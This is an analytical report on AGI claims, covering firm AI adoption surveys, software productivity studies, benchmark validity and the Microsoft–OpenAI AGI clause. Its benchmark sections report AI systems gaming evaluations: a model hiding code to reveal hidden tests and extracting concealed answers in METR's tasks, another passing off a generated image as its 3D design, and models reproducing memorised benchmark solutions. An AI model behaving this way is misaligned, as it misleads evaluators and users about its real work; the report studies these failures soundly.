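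How fast each ability is growing matters more to this dispute than the size of today's gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings. At one doubling every four months, the weaker ability would reach the stronger one's present level in a little over three years, and AI might meet the different definitions of AGI close enough together for most purposes. At the rate METR found for self-driving, reaching that level would take nearly seventeen years.

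## Whether social effects follow capability closely

Even if AI met every definition of AGI in the same year, jobs and output might not change until much later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to last decades. If they are right, statistics from the past three years, when models improved greatly, should show that many people use AI but little else has changed. The statistics on profits and total employment roughly fit that prediction, but software development has changed much faster.

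### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million. When it first asked about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share was about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that most of this increase came from the new wording. A builder who uses a chatbot only to write emails would count under the new question but might not have counted under the old one.

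Adoption has kept growing since then. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys available in October and found a rate of at least 21% in every size group. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate rose from around 30% in February to 40.7%. At that pace, all of them would be using AI in about four years, though adoption usually slows before it reaches everyone. Large firms also employ more people, so the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% on an employment-weighted basis.

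Other surveys give much higher numbers. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses found 86% (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), but the owners had all been through the bank's own training programme, so they are hardly typical.

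Most of this use is shallow. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs businesses had fully integrated it into their core operations. In the Census data, only 15% of the firms using AI had built new workflows, and 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it, like the factory owners who bought an electric generator but kept the belts and gears.

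### Time saved, profits and jobs

Most workers who use AI say it saves them time. Among Americans who had used it at work in the previous week, 31% said it saved them one to two hours and another 30% said three hours or more, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). About 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said they lost some. Even if these estimates are accurate, the total is modest. If two in five workers each save two hours of a forty-hour week, the workforce saves 2% of its time. A manager could easily miss that, especially if people don't use the time to do more work.

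The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies around the world in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

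That last figure would stay flat if AI were adding more and more to earnings at the same companies. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings, and called its impact significant, also stayed at about 6%. McKinsey finds that this successful group fundamentally redesigned its work around AI. This fits the history of electricity, although companies with good managers may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money. (McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning work.)

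The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok concludes that nearly all firms using AI don't yet report any effect on employment. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives also reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years.

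AI is taking over more work at a few firms. Among firms where AI does tasks that employees used to do, the share that said it had taken over "a large number" of those tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. These firms are only about a tenth of the firms that use AI, which are about a fifth of all firms, so the 7.1% is roughly one in 700 of all firms.

These surveys can also miss some effects on jobs. A firm can keep its total employment steady while hiring fewer beginners, and economists disagree about whether this is already happening to young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A firm may also report no change even though it would have hired ten people without AI.

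Companies have been better at predicting their use of AI than its effects. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. But 32% of McKinsey's respondents had expected AI to reduce their workforce over the past year, about twice the share who now report that it did. That share, roughly 16%, is still far higher than in the Census data, perhaps because McKinsey's respondents come from larger companies with more interest in AI.

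The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Such forecasts have a poor record, so both groups' predictions are unreliable, but the executives' answers show that even people who expect an effect don't expect a sudden one.

### From code to software people use

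Software is the best place to look for fast effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool with a similar developer's output exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

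They followed the work through several stages, including commits (saved batches of changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project) and releases (packaged versions). The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for agents that write code alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
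|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

A third kind of tool, agents that work alone, brings the total increase in commits to about 180%, while the total increase in releases is 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Demirer and colleagues could not estimate the third kind's effect on releases and counted it as zero. For the first two kinds alone, the increases are about 140% and 30%, still a large gap.

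They think the gap exists because people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra code can make up for a shortage of this human work. If it were zero, code and human work would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, enough code could largely make up for missing human work. Their estimate is 0.25, so people who work no faster than before limit most of the gain at each stage. However, they based it on autocomplete, and it underestimates the effect of newer agents on files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. These agents also seem to help directly with the later stages, so the gap may shrink as they improve.

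The effect on people who use the software is smaller still. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings they received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't serving even small groups of users better. That may go too far, because if the number of apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rises by a third.

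The developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so just as they were getting busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a 23% long-run increase in commits. Even if that increase came entirely from busy people adopting tools, it would explain only a small part of the 109%. But the study covers public projects and app stores, so it misses software that companies write for themselves. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI.

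### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The firm put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

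The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, because two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

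The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they left written comments on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers were checking 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, although that measure would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

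This company reached its target in ten months, which is hard to call slow. But it was an unusually favourable case, and even there AI helped much less with old code, which most large organisations have a lot of. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. AI companies can therefore earn much more from their customers well before those customers produce much more. Fast revenue growth is good evidence of demand but weak evidence of effects on the rest of the economy.

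The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mostly to better models. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If that is right, a more capable model raises coding activity almost at once. In the other study, He and colleagues found that output rose as developers gained experience with AI, but they could not separate this from the effect of new models. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, it appeared as large as the effects of real releases, which is a reason to doubt that the real releases caused the rises that followed them. If experience matters more, developers would need months of practice before even a very capable model had its full effect.

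### AI research as a special case

The lag between capability and social effects should be shortest in AI research, since AI companies can use their own models immediately. But they still have to check the results, and outsiders can see little of how they do it.

Open-source AI projects are a partial substitute. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 of them, from 224 organisations. It detected traces of AI in no pull requests in early 2024 and in 17% by the end of the study. The true share must be higher, because developers often leave no sign that they used AI. Throughout the study, humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors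 use AI than to how people treat AI-written code. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, though it was only about 50% even before such agents existed.

These figures show that AI is doing more of the coding in AI research, in some places with less human checking. They don't show that research is going faster. To judge that, we would need to know how much of the whole research process AI does and whether the resulting models improve more quickly. AI's share of the work can rise steeply while the rate of improvement hardly changes.

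A result by the economist Charles Jones, which Demirer and colleagues cite, suggests why. Suppose AI does some tasks at no cost and with no limit, and the remaining tasks are fairly hard to substitute for. If the automated tasks previously made up a share *s* of spending, output can grow by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *s*). Automating tasks that made up half of spending would at most double output, while automating 90% would raise it at most tenfold and 99% at most a hundredfold. If computing took up half of a laboratory's research budget, replacing every researcher would at most double its output, unless AI also found ways to use the computers better.

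Narayanan and Kapoor can use the formula to explain why impressive automation has had modest effects so far. People who expect rapid self-improvement can use it to answer that most of the gain comes near full automation, so modest effects at 50% automation are weak evidence of what happens at 95%. This is one reason Cotra's thresholds for AI research are based on how well a company would do without its people rather than on the share of tasks AI has taken over.

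### What would count against each side

The evidence for a lag is strongest for profits and total employment, which have changed little while the use of AI has grown quickly. But three years of data can't distinguish a lag of five years from one of forty, or from no effect at all. The use of AI, spending on it and the amount of code people write with it have all risen within months of better tools becoming available, so "decades" is a poor description of the lag in those areas.

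The claim of a long lag would look doubtful if app usage and software releases began to catch up with the growth in code, or if the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting higher earnings rose sharply within a couple of years. It would also be weaker if hiring clearly fell at firms that adopted AI early, compared with similar firms that waited, or if old, complicated organisations like those where the software company's tools helped least made fast gains.

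The opposite view, that large effects soon follow capability, would look much weaker if nearly all large firms were using AI by 2030 but profits, output and employment had barely changed. In AI research, the strongest evidence against it would be if a laboratory automated almost all its research tasks, including choosing experiments, and its models improved no faster than before.

Some of these comparisons may become harder to make. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Census Bureau began asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison hopes the explanation in brackets will prevent confusion. But if the measured rate of AI use drops this winter, it will be hard to tell whether firms have stopped using AI or don't think the new term covers the AI they use.

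## Whether precise benchmarks measure practical capability

A firm deciding whether to let an AI system do its accounts needs to know how often the system gets accounts right, how much it costs and whether it detects its own mistakes, not whether it is AGI. Many people would therefore replace "Is it AGI?" with narrower measurements, which people who disagree about AGI can still repeat and check. Ivanova told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. The article concludes that the term should usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark".

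Disagreements of that size occur even with benchmarks, which ought to prevent them. In 2026, one model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same test, and estimates of the length of task another model could manage ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

### Games without instructions

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system learns something new. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored below the human average on the first version, while OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98.5% on it.

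ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The model receives a grid as text and chooses an action, and the grid changes. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the model must work out both by experimenting. If it finishes a level, it moves on to the next.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model that finishes a level in forty actions when the median player took twenty loses points, because it needed more experience to learn the same thing.

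The best score at launch was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, although ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games. Testers presumably lost points by giving up on some levels or using more actions than the median player. Astra's 62.7% comes from different, unpublished games, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 48%, but Astra may well have passed the average person even by its lower score.

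The higher score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long games so that they still fit in the model's memory. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can keep any notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after each move.

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much output.

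The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

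ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it prefers that harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same conditions. OpenAI replies that customers use its models with the reasoning preserved. Both arguments are reasonable, but the adapter that preserves reasoning seems better for judging practical capability. It is also fairer for comparisons with people, who remembered their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

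Even a perfect score would only measure performance on a narrow kind of problem. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Like someone playing these games, a new employee has to learn unwritten rules by watching what happens, but in an office the rules change and the work often has no definite end.

### From success rates to hours

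Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it succeeds at each. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

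The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 coding model, METR estimated h at 2 hours 42 minutes, or 162 minutes. The data also determine k, but the table uses an assumed value of 1.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
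|---|---|
| 1.6 minutes | 99% |
| 41 minutes | 80% |
| 81 minutes | 67% |
| 162 minutes | 50% |
| 324 minutes | 33% |

The 80% time horizon in this example is 41 minutes, a quarter of the 50% figure. Someone who wanted a 99% success rate could trust the model only with tasks of less than two minutes, although a curve fitted to just over a hundred tasks is a weak guide at that level. A 50% time horizon of nearly three hours doesn't mean that a manager can safely hand over a three-hour job. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also corrects the misunderstanding that the model works for three hours. The model may finish much sooner than a person would.

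METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, so it was never very precise. With GPT-5.6 Sol the measurement broke down, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

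| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks.

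An employer would probably prefer METR's usual rule, since a programmer who copies the answer hasn't done the job. But a score under that rule depends on both a model's ability and its tendency to cheat. Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Someone worried about AI agents breaking into computers might even count a successful cheat as evidence of a capability, though not the one the task was meant to measure.

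METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on those numbers.

### Comparing AI with paid professionals

Puzzles and coding tasks may not resemble most people's work, so other tests take their tasks from jobs. For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list. A professional and an AI system both do each task, and other experts choose the better result or call it a tie.

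Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that judges in an early assessment preferred Claude Opus 4.1 to the professional in 47% of cases, but doesn't make clear whether this includes ties. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%.

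The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had already bought. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 550 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240. They include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The average project took 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

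The last result in the table comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 was second at 21.3% and Astra third at 20.8%, a difference of one project.

| Date | Best system | Projects of acceptable quality | Roughly how many of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
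| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Better models explain only part of this rise. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project, and some had only an hour. By July, agents could spend up to 24 hours on a project and up to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. They also had a second agent that criticised their drafts until it approved them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defends these changes as a way to avoid understating what the models can do. That is a good reason, but it means the table doesn't show how much the models themselves have improved.

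In late 2025, AI seemed close to professionals on GDPval and almost useless on the Remote Labor Index. The Windfall Trust attributes the gap partly to GDPval's instructions being more detailed than real clients' briefs. But Brand and Burnham found that both tests supply just the information needed. They point out that the index consists mostly of long multimedia projects, while most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which the models did better. Their explanation seems stronger, since the first projects AI managed on the index included reports and data retrieval. "Economically valuable work" covers both kinds of task, so neither score represents the whole category.

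Results on the index also fit poorly with the idea behind time horizons, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the index didn't fall as the time a person would need rose. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

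This work is also hard to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its results matched the human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, although human judges had accepted only 6.3% of its projects. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that looked like a view of its 3D design but came from an image generator. The design itself was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, which AI judges often can't do reliably. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress but not measure the absolute level of performance.

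Human judges have limits as well. Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time, but when nearly every project fails, as happened at launch, even undiscerning judges will usually agree. Brand and Burnham want to know more about how the tests encourage judges to think like paying customers rather than go by appearances.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Coding tests should be easier to mark, because a program can check the result. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real bug and the code that contains it. The model writes a fix, which passes if the corrected code satisfies a set of hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty problems by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, and kept 500.

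Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then examined the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One accepted a fix only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", though a correct fix didn't need that name. Another checked for fixes to three bugs when the description covered only one.

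If 59.4% of the 138 problems were faulty, those 82 problems made up about 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The faulty problems may therefore account for most of the apparent slowdown in coding ability.

OpenAI also found errors that raised scores. The problems came from public code that companies use for training, and all the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some descriptions or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of one task and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with the help of material it had memorized in training. Nobody knows how much the leaked answers raised scores or how much the faulty tests lowered them.

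OpenAI stopped reporting the test in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. If only about 70% are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed quite a few broken ones, which is possible because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

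OpenAI has an interest in tests that flatter its models, but these audits did not always favor the company, and one overturned OpenAI's own advice. They also show how quickly tests stop being useful. SWE-bench Verified was useful for about a year and a half. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in six months, at least with the adapter. Once several models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer show which is best or how far beyond it any of them could go, so researchers have to make a harder one.

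### Whether a test deserves its name

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale accurate to the gram can't measure height. Researchers say a test has construct validity if it measures what its name implies or its users claim. A test may lack construct validity because it is marked incorrectly, or because it covers only a small part of the ability it is supposed to measure, even if it contains no errors.

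The classic warning that a test can overstate ability is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. IEEE Spectrum points out that tests can also understate ability, since a capable test-taker may look stupid if the procedure is unfamiliar. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor memory with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was arguably an example of this. Its stolen answers in METR's tests would have overstated its ability if METR had counted them as successes.

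Evidence from inside a model can mislead in the same way. Researchers have found patterns in language models that correspond to facts about the world, and some people take these as signs of AGI. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined much simpler models and argued that such patterns appear there too, where nobody treats them as signs of intelligence. The patterns are real, but they can't distinguish intelligent systems if very simple methods also produce them.

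The tests based on paid work are probably the most valid of the three kinds for practical purposes, but their names overstate what they cover. Brand and Burnham note that remote labour includes far more than the Remote Labor Index covers, as does GDP compared with GDPval. Both tests give a system one set of instructions and judge one result, whereas real clients answer questions, change their minds and ask for revisions. About 5% of GDPval tasks ask for forecasts or analyses of a period that is now over, so a system with internet access may look up what happened.

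In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) criticizes the habit of inventing artificial tasks from intuitions about intelligence, because he thinks those intuitions have served AI badly. He would test whether systems can carry out tasks robustly. This would help with puzzles that turn out to need less intelligence than their designers expected. It wouldn't have prevented the problems with SWE-bench, which arose partly because the benchmark used real bugs from real projects. The tests had been written to check one particular repair, and the bug descriptions were for colleagues who already knew the code.

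OpenAI's remedy is to have experienced developers write coding tests from scratch, and to keep new tasks private so that models can't memorise them. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faulty questions. An independent party could do so, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, and OpenAI found that AI agents can now do much of the checking. ARC Prize has responded to its own dispute more simply, by publishing results for both harnesses. METR similarly addresses cheating by giving three estimates, which are more useful together than any one alone.

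Brand and Burnham want larger tasks in the untidy setting of a real business. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, partly does this by giving the model duplicate files and papers from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%. But realism usually makes a result less precise. A month-long project with a demanding client tests a consultant much better than a tidy question does, but nobody can repeat it identically for ten models.

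### From a score to a job

A careful benchmark can establish that a system did specific tasks to a given standard, with a given set of tools and budget. If several systems were tested under the same conditions, it can also show which did best, and a series of such results can show how fast they are improving. These facts are useful and much easier to check than an announcement of AGI.

Claims about jobs need more evidence than this, but test developers sometimes make them anyway. Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index with the question "Can AI actually automate jobs?" and presented it as a way to track AI's impact on jobs. After the November result, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score can't keep doubling at that rate, because it would pass 100% in less than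 four months. Welingelichte Kringen adds that a score of 41% on these projects doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work, since the index leaves out conversations with clients and projects that run for months.

A client who ordered ten such projects from Fable 5.2 would get about four good ones and have to work out which four. Checking takes time and sometimes expertise, which the score doesn't include. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI system with full marks on these tests would change how people work more than whether they work. People would spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

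Researchers have to look at the job market to find out what happens to jobs. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) used the text of 34.8 million American job postings and weekly records of AI agent use. He measured a firm's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with that use. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, growth in job postings was 2.11% lower over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, the difference was 4.73%. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

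This is some of the best evidence so far that a gain in capability can affect hiring within months, which counts against a delay of decades. But it is indirect. Investors may have marked down firms that were going to hire less anyway, and fewer postings don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Tsyvinski also found no significant relationship for AI use in general after accounting for agents, so a rising score on a chatbot test would have been a poor guide even to the direction of the effect.

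Upwork, the source of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, has studied its own market with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies stand to gain from good news about AI and freelancers. Still, nobody could have predicted the larger budgets from the share of old projects that an AI agent can finish alone.

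## What happened when contracts, forecasts and laws used the word

A contract, unlike a benchmark score, creates obligations. For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Forecasters and legislators have also had to define the term or work without a definition.

### Microsoft's rights until AGI

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's public wording back to July 2019. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing but didn't want to switch to building products, so it announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

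OpenAI's published definition, in its charter, described AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft and OpenAI could argue for years about what "most" meant, and OpenAI would have the advantage because its board had the power to declare AGI. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* mentions earlier warnings that this power left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's definitions, though Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, played down the risk.

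In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more specific test in 2023. They had not disclosed the agreement, so the evidence for it is a press report about documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, or about $100 billion.

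This is a strange definition of intelligence but a fairly sensible contract term, since it roughly meant that Microsoft would keep its rights until the investors could expect their full return. It was still imprecise, because the reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to forecast. OpenAI might have claimed that a new model would earn $10 billion a year for ten years, and Microsoft might have replied that a competitor would undercut it within two years.

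The companies changed the procedure in 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum in September, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of a binding agreement on 28 October. Under the new terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify this. The table compares the published terms with those that replaced them six months later. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

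| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API | Until AGI | None; OpenAI may use any cloud |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
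| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms had already made the word less important. Under the original clause, Microsoft would have lost access to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The October terms let Microsoft keep the models until 2032 whether or not that happened. But AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object.

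A panel can be a good way to handle a vague term, but this one would have no earlier rulings on AGI to guide it. When judges apply a contract word like "reasonable", they can draw on centuries of cases. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticised the companies for not disclosing the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. Altman and Nadella had no shared definition even in a joint podcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist also said they would work towards an autonomous AI researcher and "define what that means" when the time came, an approach unlikely to work well in a contract.

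When OpenAI announced new funding and new partners on 27 February 2026, the two companies tried to reassure people that nothing between them had changed. They said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI (2026), that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were the same as before. This confirmed that the contract defined AGI, but didn't reveal whether the definition was the reported profit test, the charter's wording or something else.

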